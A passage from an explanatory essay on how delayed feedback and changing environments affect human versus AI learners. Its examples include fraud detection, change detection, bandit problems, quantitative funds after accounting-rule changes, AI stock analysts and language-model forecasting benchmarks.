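When outcomes return at once, the gap between the person and the AI depends on how many cases each sees. The person's error variance is about 32 times the AI's with slow drift and more than 150 times with fast drift. When both wait 30 days for outcomes, the person's error variance is only 1.6 times the AI's with slow drift and 5% higher with fast drift. The delay adds the same term, qD, to both error variances, and seeing more cases cannot reduce it. Even with infinitely many cases a day, the AI's error variance with slow drift would fall only from 0.306 to 0.300.

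In this model, a shared delay takes away most of the AI's advantage but never puts the person ahead. To beat the AI, the person has to get feedback about 19 days sooner when drift is slow, because the AI's volume makes up for a shorter head start. When drift is fast, they need slightly more than a day and a half. A person who gets feedback within 3 days, perhaps because customers call them directly, beats an AI that waits 30 days whether drift is slow or fast, but by far more when it is fast.

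Whether faster drift hurts the AI or the person more depends on the measure, as it did with the drop and the recovery time. If both wait 30 days for feedback and q rises from 0.01 to 1, the AI's error variance grows by a larger factor, becoming 98 times as large compared with 64 times for the person. But the person's error variance grows by a larger amount, 31.1 compared with 29.7 for the AI.

Worst-case analyses also show that delay and change make each other more harmful. In a stable environment with random outcomes, a delay adds a loss that doesn't keep growing as the learner makes more decisions, according to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). In a changing environment, the delay causes further loss after each change. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* that the worst-case loss, compared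 with always knowing the best current decision, grows at least as fast as the square root of the product of the delay and the amount of change. If both quadruple, this minimum loss roughly quadruples too.

### Learning before the outcome arrives

Image classifiers can become much less accurate when feedback arrives late. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on streams of images and delayed the correct labels by a set number of batches. On the largest data set, the model had to identify where each of 39 million photographs was taken. Its accuracy was 20.2% when labels arrived at once and 11.7% when they arrived 100 batches late. A delay of just 10 batches caused about half of this loss, and extra computing power made up for only part of it.

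Another data set consists of yearbook portraits, in which men's appearance changed markedly in the 1970s. The model's accuracy dipped slightly and soon recovered when labels arrived immediately, but it fell further and recovered later when they were delayed by 10 or 50 batches.

Botos and colleagues also tried to use the new pictures before their labels arrived. Their best method trains the model on the old labelled pictures most similar to the newest unlabelled ones. On a collection of landmark photographs, this recovered all of the accuracy lost to a 10-batch delay and 87% of the accuracy lost to a 100-batch delay. On the yearbook portraits it recovered almost nothing, which they attribute to the small data set and the difficulty of the task without prior knowledge of fashion. It makes sense that the method works best when new cases resemble old ones, since it still relies on what the old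 labels meant.

Vernade and colleagues propose using early signals. For example, a bookseller that wants to recommend books people will read knows immediately whether they downloaded a book, but learns only much later whether they read it. If the popularity of books changes quickly but the chance that a downloaded book gets read stays the same, the bookseller can estimate popularity from recent downloads and the chance of reading from years of old outcomes. The slow feedback then matters much less, because it is only needed to estimate the chance of reading, which doesn't change.

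Early signals help with late feedback only while their link to the final outcome is stable. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an opponent can change the link at will, early signals don't improve the rate at which losses grow. If the link is stable, they help when there are fewer possible signals than rounds of delay. For example, with 10 options, a delay of 100 rounds and 5 possible signals, the formulas give a loss about 2.7 times smaller with early signals than without them, ignoring constants and logarithms.

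A fraud team could use a customer's worried phone call as an early signal, and so could a model given a transcript. But fraudsters may learn which signals a shop watches and start to fake or avoid them. Early signals are therefore likely to be more reliable when customers' habits change than when fraudsters are adapting to the shop's defences.

### Noticing a sudden change

When the environment changes suddenly, the learner first has to notice the change. A standard method is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

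Suppose the share of fraudulent orders of one type jumps from 1% to 5%. A fraudulent order is five times as likely under the new rate, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, to the score. An honest order is slightly less likely under the new rate, so each one subtracts about 0.04. The score never goes below zero. It stays near zero most of the time before the change, then rises by an average of 0.041 per order afterwards.

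That average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new pattern and the old, which measures how much evidence of the change a typical new case provides. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), the number of cases CUSUM needs to detect a change is roughly the logarithm of the average number of cases between false alarms, divided by this divergence. With one false alarm per 10,000 orders, detection takes about 223 orders. With one per million, it takes about 335, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer makes detection take only about 50% longer.

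CUSUM is also the best possible rule by a worst-case standard that Gary Lorden introduced in 1971. An expert with the same cases and the same knowledge of both patterns therefore can't do better by that standard. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts the standard's history.

Suppose the AI sees 10,000 of these orders a day and the person sees 25, and each tolerates one false alarm every 400 days. Because the AI sees more orders, it needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so it takes about 368 orders to notice the change, while the person takes about 223. But the AI gets its orders in under an hour, while the person needs about 9 days. If both learn the outcomes after 30 days, the AI notices the change after 30 days and the person after 39. If the person instead learns the outcomes after 3 days, they notice the change after 12.

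The result is different if the share of fraud rises only from 1% to 2%, because each order then provides less than a tenth as much evidence. The person now needs about 2,350 orders, which take 94 days to arrive. Even if the person learns each outcome within 3 days and the AI has to wait 30, the AI detects the change more than two months earlier. A head start therefore helps the person most when the change is easy to detect.

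These calculations assume that the learner knows what the new pattern will look like. A shop facing an unfamiliar scheme usually doesn't, and once it has noticed the change, it still has to work out what to do.

### When finding out costs money

So far, the learner has found out the outcome of each case, whatever it decided. But a shop that blocks an order usually never learns whether the order was honest. Researchers study this as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and sees only the result of the one they play. They can *explore* by trying a machine that looks worse or *exploit* by playing the one that looks best.

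Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, found a limit on how well anyone can play when the payouts change. Let K be the number of machines, T the number of plays, and V the total amount by which the average payouts may move. Whatever strategy the gambler uses, there is a pattern of change for which the total loss, compared with always playing the best machine, is at least

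C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where C is a constant. If the payouts never change, good strategies have losses that grow only with the square root of T.

The proof divides the T plays into batches of B plays each. At the start of each batch, a new random draw decides which machine pays slightly more than the others, so what the gambler learned in earlier batches is useless. Within a batch, the gambler can't reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 1/√B, so the proof makes the advantage about that size, and the gambler loses roughly 1/√B per play. Shorter batches increase this loss but use up more of the permitted change, V, because the payouts move by about 1/√B in each of the T/B batches. Using all of V makes B about (T/V)^(2/3), and multiplying the loss per play by T gives V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The number of machines, K, adds the factor K^(1/3).

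Making more decisions also lowers the bound. Suppose an AI makes 400 times as many decisions as a person in the same year. In a stable environment, its average loss per decision could be about 20 times smaller (the square root of 400). If the environment changes by the same amount for both, the bound is about 7 times smaller (the cube root of 400). The AI still has a large advantage, but change reduces it even when feedback is immediate. These are worst cases, so both may have much smaller losses in a real environment.

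Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that a gambler can reach the best possible growth rate by starting afresh at regular intervals, using only a recent window of results, or giving older results less weight. But the right interval or window depends on how much change to expect. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound on the loss from adapting without knowing this.

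Faster change may not always call for more exploring. In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) simulated 25,000 organisations, each choosing among ten options over 500 periods. Each period had some chance of a shock, which gave every option a 50% chance of getting a new, random success rate. As shocks became more common, the best amount of exploring rose slightly at first and then fell.

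Change makes old knowledge less valuable, which is a reason to explore, but it also shortens the time that the organisation's new discoveries stay useful. If the chance of a shock is 1% per period, an option keeps its success rate for an average of 200 periods, so a good discovery can justify a long search. At 32%, the average is about 6 periods, which is too short to try all ten options even once.

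Posen and Levinthal illustrate this with American carmakers after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply. General Motors invested in an electric car, the Volt, while Ford mostly improved its existing engines and models. Oil prices had dropped again by the time the Volt went on sale in 2010. The example is weak because whether the investment looks like a mistake depends on the end date chosen, and Posen and Levinthal concede in a footnote that later rises in fuel prices might still make it worthwhile.

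A more serious problem is that the simulated organisations average all the results they have ever had from an option, so after a long run of successes, it takes a long run of failures to lower the average much. *Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014), a reply to the paper, simulates organisations that compare the older and newer halves of their experience with an option. The more the two halves differ, the more likely the organisations are to discard the older one. When they do, they also give options they haven't tried recently a fresh chance. Over 5,000 periods, these organisations did much better than the original ones, which under the heaviest turbulence did no better than choosing at random.

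After this correction, the best amount of exploring over the long run still fell as shocks became more common, but it fell steadily, without the initial rise. Pooling experience can ease the problem, since an AI system that works in many shops can use a discovery from one shop in all the others before that discovery becomes outdated.

### What the models leave out

In these models, nobody tells the person or the AI about a change. Suppose someone who knows the fraudsters' new habits gives the shop an estimate of the current average order value, with a typical error of $1. With fast drift and a 30-day delay, the AI's error variance was 30. Combining its estimate with the tip reduces this to about 0.97, so one rough but current tip is far more informative than 10,000 exact cases a day that arrive a month late. The tip helps the person just as much, so in a fast-changing environment the important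 question may be who hears it first.

The models also leave out causal understanding. Changes in a random walk are unpredictable, but many real changes have a direction and a cause. If fraudsters are raising their orders by 20 cents a day because the shop has relaxed a spending limit, someone who understands this can add $6 to a 30-day-old estimate and remove most of the error. They can also predict that the rise will stop at the new limit. Causal understanding helps only a learner whose explanations are usually right, because a mistaken theory will make the estimate worse.

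Finally, the models assume that each learner's cases are a fair sample. If the AI sees outcomes only for orders it allowed, and it tends to block the more expensive ones, its estimate of the average will be too low. More such cases won't correct this. A $1 bias adds 1 to the average squared error, so with slow drift and no delay the AI's error rises from 0.006 to 1.006, about five times that of a person with 25 fairly chosen cases a day. But the person's cases may be biased too, since analysts often see only the orders a model has already flagged as suspicious.

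## Investment funds after a change in the rules

Funds adapting to a new accounting rule don't face several of the obstacles that the models left out. Everyone can read the rule in advance and knows when it takes effect, and funds see the prices of their shares every day. Prices are prompt feedback, though noisy, since a share can rise for many reasons. If people and machines still adapt differently, the delay in seeing outcomes can't be the only reason.

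*The Effect of New Accounting Standards on the Performance of Quantitative Investors* (Dyer, Guest and Yu, 2021) compares two kinds of US mutual fund before and after three new accounting rules. In *quantitative funds*, computer models choose most of the trades, while in *discretionary funds*, people do. In the February 2021 draft, the quantitative funds fell behind the discretionary funds by the equivalent of 3.3% a year, then caught up within about a year. The results in the version published later are more favorable to the quantitative funds.

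### How a number changes when the company doesn't

Suppose investors value a company at $200 million. Its assets minus its liabilities, known as its *book value*, come to $100 million, so its book-to-market ratio is 0.5. The company's pension plan is $20 million short of what it owes to retired staff. Before December 2006, US companies could report such a shortfall only in the footnotes to their accounts. A new standard then made them count it as a liability, which would cut this company's book value to $80 million and its ratio to 0.4.

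The new rules don't change what the company owes, but they lower its book-to-market ratio. Many funds treat a high ratio as a sign that a share is cheap, so a model trained on twenty years of these ratios now rates the share as more expensive. This is concept drift, because a ratio of 0.4 no longer means what it did under the old rules.

The second standard, from December 2008, concerned noncontrolling interests. If a company owns 80% of a subsidiary, its accounts include the whole subsidiary, and the other owners' 20% is the noncontrolling interest. Some companies had listed this share among their liabilities, and others had put it in a category between liabilities and equity. The new standard moved it into equity, where it made up about 4% of the average company's total.

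The third, from December 2018, covered leases. A chain that rents its shops had to add the leases to its balance sheet as both an asset and a debt. If it earns $15 million on assets of $300 million and adds $100 million of leases, its return on assets falls from 5% to 3.75%, even though it sells as much as before. Its book value barely changes, because the new asset and the new debt roughly cancel out.

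In real cases, the effect of a rule change is a little harder to isolate. Dyer and colleagues cite evidence that the second standard let some companies borrow more, because their debts now looked smaller relative to their equity. Congress also passed a law in August 2006 that required companies to fund their pensions faster.

### How far the funds fell behind

Dyer and colleagues sorted the funds by counting phrases such as "quantitative model" and "multi-factor" in each fund's regulatory filings. They classed the tenth of funds with the most phrases as quantitative and those with none as discretionary, and left out the rest. Fund managers increasingly use these phrases as advertising, so the cutoff rises from year to year. The top tenth averaged 28 phrases in 2003 and 162 in 2019.

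In the year before the new standards, quantitative funds earned 0.05 percentage points a month more than discretionary funds. In the year after, they earned 0.27 points a month less, a change of 0.32 points. Allowing for differences in the funds' age, size, fees and strategy reduces the change to 0.28 points a month, or 3.3% a year. That is large compared with the average fund's return of about 11% a year.

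The table shows how the monthly gap changed over time, in percentage points. A negative number means that quantitative funds did worse relative to discretionary funds than they had before the standard.

| Standard | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Noncontrolling interests | −0.71 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Leases | −0.27 | −0.02 | no data yet | no data yet |
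| All three | −0.37 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

The first-year gaps for all three standards add up to a shortfall of about 2.9 points, roughly three quarters of it from the first six months. None of the second-year figures differs reliably from zero, though they cover only the first two standards. The pension standard doesn't show a quick recovery, because its gap was larger in the second half of the first year than in the first half.

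These figures compare the two groups only with each other, so they can't show how much either lost compared with an investor who understood the new rule perfectly. People may also have trouble adjusting to a new standard. In a Duke University dissertation, Haithcock (2026) studied 47 updates to US accounting standards and found that investors traded less around earnings announcements after an update. The fall was larger for private investors than for institutions.

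### Why the machines were slow

Dyer and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a program that reads a company's book value from a database may not detect that the figure now includes something new. Second, even a manager who knows about the change relies on *backtesting*, checking how well a trading rule would have worked on past data. Until enough companies have reported under the new standard, the manager has little data for testing a revised rule.

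The second reason is less convincing than it seems. Companies had already disclosed their pension shortfalls and leases in footnotes, so a fund could have calculated past book values under the new standard. It could also have kept its old model and added the $20 million back to the example company's book value before running it. The fund would have needed no new outcomes to do this, only somebody who knew that the correction was necessary.

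Funds also had plenty of warning. According to WorldQuant's *The Quiet Revolution of Lease Accounting*, the board that sets US accounting standards began to discuss leases seriously in 2006 and released the standard in 2016, after drafts and public comment. Yet according to a Morgan Stanley research note reported in Hargreaves (2019), *New Accounting Rules May Take Quants By Surprise*, the new lease rules were catching out quantitative hedge funds.

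A more likely explanation is that the correction, though easy for one company, is tedious to repeat for thousands. *What impact have new accounting standards had on quant funds?* (Swedroe, 2021) describes a November 2021 revision of the draft in which the losses were concentrated among funds that held more stocks. A manager with forty companies can read all their footnotes, but a quantitative fund with a thousand needs somebody to program the adjustment, and companies don't all lay out their footnotes in the same way.

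The funds seem to have fixed their models rather than abandoned them. Dyer and colleagues found no shift away from strategies based on accounting data. They did find more trading, which is what we would expect if the models mistook bookkeeping changes for news about the companies. Alpha Architect's *New Accounting Standards and the Performance of Quantitative Investors*, a summary for investors, attributes the losses to trading costs, but those costs look too small to explain them. In the February draft, the extra trades came to about 7% of a fund's portfolio a year. Even if selling those shares and buying others cost 2% of their value, the fund would lose only 0.14% a year. Most of the 3.3% would have to come from holding the wrong shares, or from something unrelated to accounting.

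### Was it really the accounting?

If the accounting changes caused the gap, the funds that rely most on accounting data should have lost most. *Value funds* look for shares that are cheap compared with the company's accounts. Among the funds with the highest book-to-market ratios, the gap was 0.44 points a month larger than among the rest, whose gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra gap was largest for the standard on noncontrolling interests, at one point a month. It was smallest for the lease standard, at 0.24, which makes sense because that standard hardly changes book value.

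Dyer and colleagues then looked at funds that favour shares with rising prices, a strategy called *momentum*, and at funds that favour large companies. Both strategies use market prices, which accounting standards don't redefine. Neither group did significantly worse than other quantitative funds, and Dyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause was accounting.

The check on large companies gives the explanation little support. It tests whether quantitative funds that favour large companies lost more than other quantitative funds, not whether they lost at all. Adding the two estimates in the draft gives a gap of about 0.29 points a month for these funds, practically the same as for the whole sample. The same sum for momentum funds gives 0.16, which fits the explanation better. A fund can favour large companies and also use accounting data, so the large-company result doesn't refute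 the explanation.

Swedroe's more basic objection is that a quantitative value fund may hold cheaper shares than a discretionary one. Cheap shares sometimes do badly for years, and the quantitative fund would then fall behind with or without a new standard. The draft's controls can't rule this out, because they sort funds into only three groups by book-to-market ratio, and two funds in the top group can differ a lot. Swedroe would have liked a placebo test on a period when cheap shares did badly and no rule changed. He also points out that quantitative value strategies had one of their best runs on record in the six years after important accounting changes in 2001.

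Human involvement seems to have helped. When Dyer and colleagues widened the quantitative group from the top tenth of funds to the top half, the gap shrank from 0.28 points a month to 0.12. If the original tenth still trailed by 0.28, the added funds trailed by only about 0.08. Quantitative funds with high management fees, which may reflect more spending on people, also did better than those with low fees, even after Dyer and colleagues allowed for past returns. But a fund that mixes models with human judgment also invests less of its money according to its models, so it could lose less even if nobody there noticed the new standard.

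By Swedroe's account, the November 2021 revision lowered the estimated gap from 3.3% to 2.73% a year. The version in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, *New accounting standards and the performance of quantitative investors* (Dyer, Guest and Yu, 2025), shifts the emphasis and concludes that quantitative funds are "generally proficient" at adapting to accounting changes. It reports that a few standards which greatly changed key figures put these funds behind for a time, while others had no such effect. It also connects the losses to the particular stocks that the standards affected. This partly answers Swedroe, since the effects of a general slump in value shares would not be concentrated in those stocks.

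Dyer and colleagues chose the draft's three standards for their size. They started with 74 proposals, kept the ten that drew the most public comments, and narrowed these down to standards that changed the balance sheet by bringing in information companies mostly disclosed already. The 3.3% in this early draft therefore measures the reaction to unusually big changes. The published conclusion, that people have no general advantage, is a better guide to ordinary accounting changes.

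### What long averages hide

Over long periods, quantitative and discretionary funds perform about equally well. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. It classed a fund as systematic (quantitative) if its description contained a term such as "algorithm" or "computer". Among funds that trade mainly in company shares, the systematic ones earned 1.1% a year and the discretionary ones 1.2%, after subtracting fees and the returns available from well-known strategies. The systematic funds' returns also fluctuated less.

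Among *macro funds*, which bet on broad movements in currencies, bonds and other markets, the systematic ones earned 4.9% and the discretionary ones 1.6%, but the systematic funds' returns fluctuated about twice as much. Harvey and colleagues conclude that investors have no good reason to distrust systematic funds. Most of these researchers had ties to Man Group, which runs such funds.

Average returns are a poor measure of how well a fund adapts. Three losses of 2.9 points, each in the first year after a big change, average about half a point a year over the 17 years of the Dyer data. A quantitative fund could easily make that up with lower fees or fewer careless trades in ordinary years, so its average return would match a discretionary fund's even though it fell behind after every big change.

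An average over many funds can also recover even when no single fund does. Suppose a tenth of the systematic funds fail to adapt to a change and close, and funds with newer models replace them. The average then returns to its earlier level because investors have moved their money. The industry does recover in this case, but people whose savings were in the closed funds don't benefit.

Harvey and colleagues report one result that bears more directly on change. Systematic macro funds behaved partly as if they held insurance that pays out when the stock market moves sharply in either direction. This cost them money in most years. One likely reason for the pattern is *trend following*, a rule that buys whatever has been rising and sells whatever has been falling. When markets reverse and keep moving in the new direction, the rule changes its trades without retraining. The fraud model that receives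 recent fraud rates as an input adjusts in much the same way.

Dyer and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Abis, which found that quantitative mutual funds that pick shares did worse than discretionary ones, especially during financial crises. This would make sense if people notice sooner that old patterns have broken down. But a crisis also makes some shares much riskier than others, and a fund holding the riskier ones will lose more even if its model is up to date. Quantitative funds may not all do badly in a crisis, because they use different rules. A rule that follows prices may do well in a long slump, while one that buys cheap companies may keep buying ones that are about to fail.

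A small change in how a market works can help one kind of trading program and hurt another. In 2001, US stock exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. According to a trading handbook cited by Dyer and colleagues, this helped high-frequency traders, whose programs profit from speed, and hurt programs that bet on price differences between similar shares.

### August 2007

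Quantitative funds have also failed together. In August 2007, losses at large financial institutions forced many quantitative hedge funds to sell at the same time. Because their models used similar signals, they held many of the same shares, and each fund's sales pushed down the value of the others' holdings. They also had to buy back shares they had bet against, which pushed those prices up. Dyer and colleagues cite a simulation by Khandani and Lo in which a quantitative strategy lost about 25% in a week when the stock market rose 1.5%.

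This could have happened even if the models were right about every company. The number of other funds using the same signals with borrowed money had changed, and a model trained on company accounts and past prices has no input for that. More frequent retraining would not have helped much either. A model retrained on that week's prices might have started to rate good companies as bad, even though the sellers simply needed cash.

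Outside such weeks, quantitative funds are not especially alike. Harvey and colleagues found that the results of systematic hedge funds differed from one another about as much as those of discretionary funds. But funds that differ in many small ways can still depend on the same few signals when everyone has to sell, so an investor who spread money over ten systematic funds may have been less safe than their differing results in most months suggested.

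August 2007 may also explain why the pension standard doesn't fit the pattern in the table. It falls in the second half of the first year under that standard, when the gap was largest. The losses weren't limited to funds that rely on accounting data. The draft's estimates, added together, put momentum funds about 0.46 points a month behind in that year, further than the quantitative funds as a whole, though the estimate is imprecise. At least part of the underperformance that seems to come from adapting to the pension standard may therefore come from holding the same investments as everyone else. The gap after the lease standard is harder to dismiss because 2019 was a much calmer year.

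### An AI analyst and its human rivals

Fund returns depend on fees, trading costs and forced sales as well as the quality of forecasts. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI forecasts directly. Stock analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which predict a share's price in twelve months. Cao and colleagues built an "AI analyst" that made the same kind of prediction from company reports, industry figures and economic data available just before each human forecast. It combined several machine-learning methods and didn't use the analysts' predictions.

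The AI analyst was more accurate than 55.9% of the human forecasts from 2001 to 2018. Cao and colleagues say they kept improving the model until they were confident it would beat the analysts as a whole, so this result was partly expected. When they used machine learning to predict and remove the analysts' habitual errors, the corrected human forecasts beat the AI 48.2% of the time, up from 44.2%. By their calculation, about 69% of the AI's advantage came from these human errors rather than from knowing more.

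People still did better than the AI on small companies whose shares rarely trade, companies whose value lies mostly in things like patents and brands, and companies at risk of failing. In a summary of an earlier draft, Cao, Wang and Yang add that analysts tended to do better when a whole industry was in trouble. They think this is because the AI has difficulty learning from rare events such as industry recessions. Meehl's formula had a similar problem, since it had no way to learn about broken legs.

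Late feedback may be part of the reason too. A twelve-month forecast can't be checked for a year, so when an industry gets into trouble, the newest forecasts the model can learn from were made a year earlier. Analysts wait just as long to find out whether their own forecasts were right, but they can telephone the company, or reason that an airline will suffer when oil prices double.

The analysts and the AI also made different mistakes. When Cao and colleagues gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as an extra input, the combination beat the AI alone in 55.8% of cases. It avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the AI's. Changes in the environment often produce extreme errors, so avoiding them may matter more to an investor than a slight improvement in average accuracy.

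The AI's advantage shrank as the analysts got new tools. Over the period, data companies began to sell information such as satellite pictures of shops' car parks, which show how busy the shops are. These data covered some companies earlier than others, so Cao and colleagues could compare forecasts made before and after a company was covered. Analysts gained on the AI after coverage began, mainly those whose employers had hired people with AI skills.

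The comparison was between a model with a fixed list of inputs and people who could add to theirs, so it doesn't show that people learned better than a machine. The AI analyst never received the satellite data. The human analysts were better at finding a new source of information, but they needed other machine-learning models to do much of the work of interpreting the pictures.

### Could a model just read the new standard?

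A language model has no fixed list of inputs. It could read the new lease standard on the day of its release, go through the footnotes of a thousand companies, and restate their accounts under the old definition so that an existing trading model keeps working. This tedious work seems to have taken the older funds months, and it would become much easier. How well models use such new information is a question for forecasting research, but the accounting case is favourable because the written rule sets out which number moves where.

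A model can learn from a new standard that pension shortfalls now count as liabilities, but it still has to wait for prices to show whether investors will start to give them more attention. If every fund's model reads the standard on the same morning, none gains an advantage over the others. If the models also misread it in the same way, the funds might all sell the same shares, as funds did in August 2007.

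None of these studies tested a model that could read the rule. The Harvey data end in 2014, the Cao data in 2018 and the Dyer draft's data in 2019, before language models were good enough to do this work. Researchers can't test a current model on the old cases, because its training text probably describes what happened to company accounts and share prices after 2018. The test has to use a standard that takes effect after the model's training ended. A good test would compare the same model with and without the text of the standard, an ordinary quantitative model and a group of human managers, month by month over the first year.

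It would also need many independent traders. Suppose a fund's monthly return typically differs from that of its peers by 2 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the new standard. Researchers usually treat a gap as more than luck if it is at least twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance causes in an estimate. By that test, detecting a gap of 0.28 points a month would take about 204 monthly results, or 17 years of data from a single fund. Dyer and colleagues had 6,027 monthly results from quantitative funds, and their pension estimate was still only marginally significant. A contest among five or six language models over a few months would mostly measure luck. Running a hundred copies of each model wouldn't help much, because copies that read the same news tend to make the same trades.

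## Forecasting from fresh information

A language model's training text stops at some date, its *training cut-off*, but people keep asking it about the present. Suppose the text ended a year ago, when Smith was finance minister. Jones has since taken over and is now in trouble. If someone asks the model whether the finance minister will still be in office on Friday, it may answer about the wrong person unless it also gets recent news.

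### From search to probability

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, gave models separate tools for searching, reading and calculating. With tools like these, a model can deal with the question about the minister in five steps:

1. It writes a search query and gets back a list of articles with titles, dates and short extracts. A query that names Smith will mostly find old articles, so outdated knowledge can already do harm at this point.
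2. It selects the articles worth opening, preferably this week's reports over last year's profile of Smith.
3. It reads them in full and may search again for something they mention.
4. It weighs the news against what it learned in training, such as how often ministers resign.
5. It answers with a probability.

Weighing the news is probably the hardest step. Suppose a finance minister has a 5% chance of leaving in any given week, which is odds of 5 to 95. This week, several members of the minister's own party have called for a resignation. If such calls are ten times as common in weeks when a minister leaves as in other weeks, the odds rise to 50 to 95, or a probability of about 34%. A model that answers 10% has raised its estimate too little, while one that answers 90% has failed to account for how rarely ministers leave.

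The forecasting platform Metaculus runs 65 simple bots that mostly search the news once, put the results into a fixed prompt, forecast five times and combine the answers. The prompt contains instructions to describe the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario leading to each answer. It also contains advice to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice except just after something has changed.

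Fresh news clearly helps models forecast. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events from spring 2026, and all 12 forecast better with research tools than without them. Forecasts made with the tools also improved as an event went on, especially on dates with a lot of new evidence, while those made without tools stayed equally poor. Notes carried over from earlier dates cut the cost of research by a median of 24%, but made only 6 of the 12 models more accurate.

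News can also keep an older model competitive. OpenAI's o3 clearly led Metaculus's own bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it still came fourth of 65, about level with the newer GPT-5.2, though the margins of error were wide.

### When the old fact wins

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model's training had covered both the old and new facts, but the model still gave the old one. For example, a model might name Smith as the current officeholder even though its training text also included Jones's later appointment. Putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases, but the researchers already knew which cases to look at. The best automatic method for finding such conflicts was only slightly better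 than chance, so a company can't easily tell in advance which answers will be out of date.

Hossain and colleagues tested what models had learned in training. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests how models respond to news. The researchers matched 1,613 news items with questions on Metaculus and had each model forecast once without the news and once with it. They then compared the model's revision with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

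The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or no change) at most 35% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models respond far too weakly to new evidence. When they asked the models directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving the two larger models all the news since the question opened, instead of just the latest item, made them slightly worse.

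This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison also somewhat favored the crowd. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report a shift from 62% to 65%, which counted as a movement when the crowd made it. A second measure, taken from the models' internal probabilities, avoided this problem but gave equally poor results. In the main test, each model was also given only one headline, while the crowd could have read everything published since the question opened.

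Newer models respond to new information, at least in simple cases. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave them everyday situations followed by one new sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, until the reader learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. In 15 set-ups, including one with GPT-6.1 Sol, the models' answers shifted an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. In 13 of those set-ups, the answers shifted less when the prompt presented the new sentence as something "someone said", which is a sensible way to treat hearsay.

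Nobody knows whether 16 to 29 points is the right amount, because the people who labelled the sentences marked only the direction. The sentences also don't contradict anything the models had learned as a fact, so they are an easier test than the change from Smith to Jones.

A model can also rely too much on what it reads. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about outdated documents that override a model's correct answer. A model that would have correctly answered Jones might find the old profile of Smith and answer Smith instead. So searching more doesn't protect against outdated information unless the model also checks dates.

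### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments are the closest thing to a large comparison between AI and skilled people on current events. Many use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 34% that Jones will leave scores (0.34 − 1)² = 0.44 if Jones leaves and 0.34² = 0.12 if Jones stays. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

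The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.24 on average, and one who says 100% will score a worse 0.40, even though both would bet on the same outcome.

But a good average score can hide a poor response to change. Suppose something unexpected happens in 10 of 100 questions. One forecaster gives it a 10% chance every time and has an average Brier score of 0.09. Another gives it a 27% chance on the 90 questions where it doesn't happen and 50% on the 10 where it does. This forecaster also averages 0.09, so the two would tie in a tournament. But on the 10 questions where the world changed, the first scores 0.81 and the second a better 0.25.

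### The claim of parity

*ForecastBench* is a continuously updated contest between AI systems and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026 its organisers reported that AI models had likely matched the superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before giving the final answer.

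The contest has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on these in May. *Market questions* come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability estimate. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

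The evidence for parity is the lack of a clear difference in accuracy. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. A real difference could still exist but be too small to detect with this many questions. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

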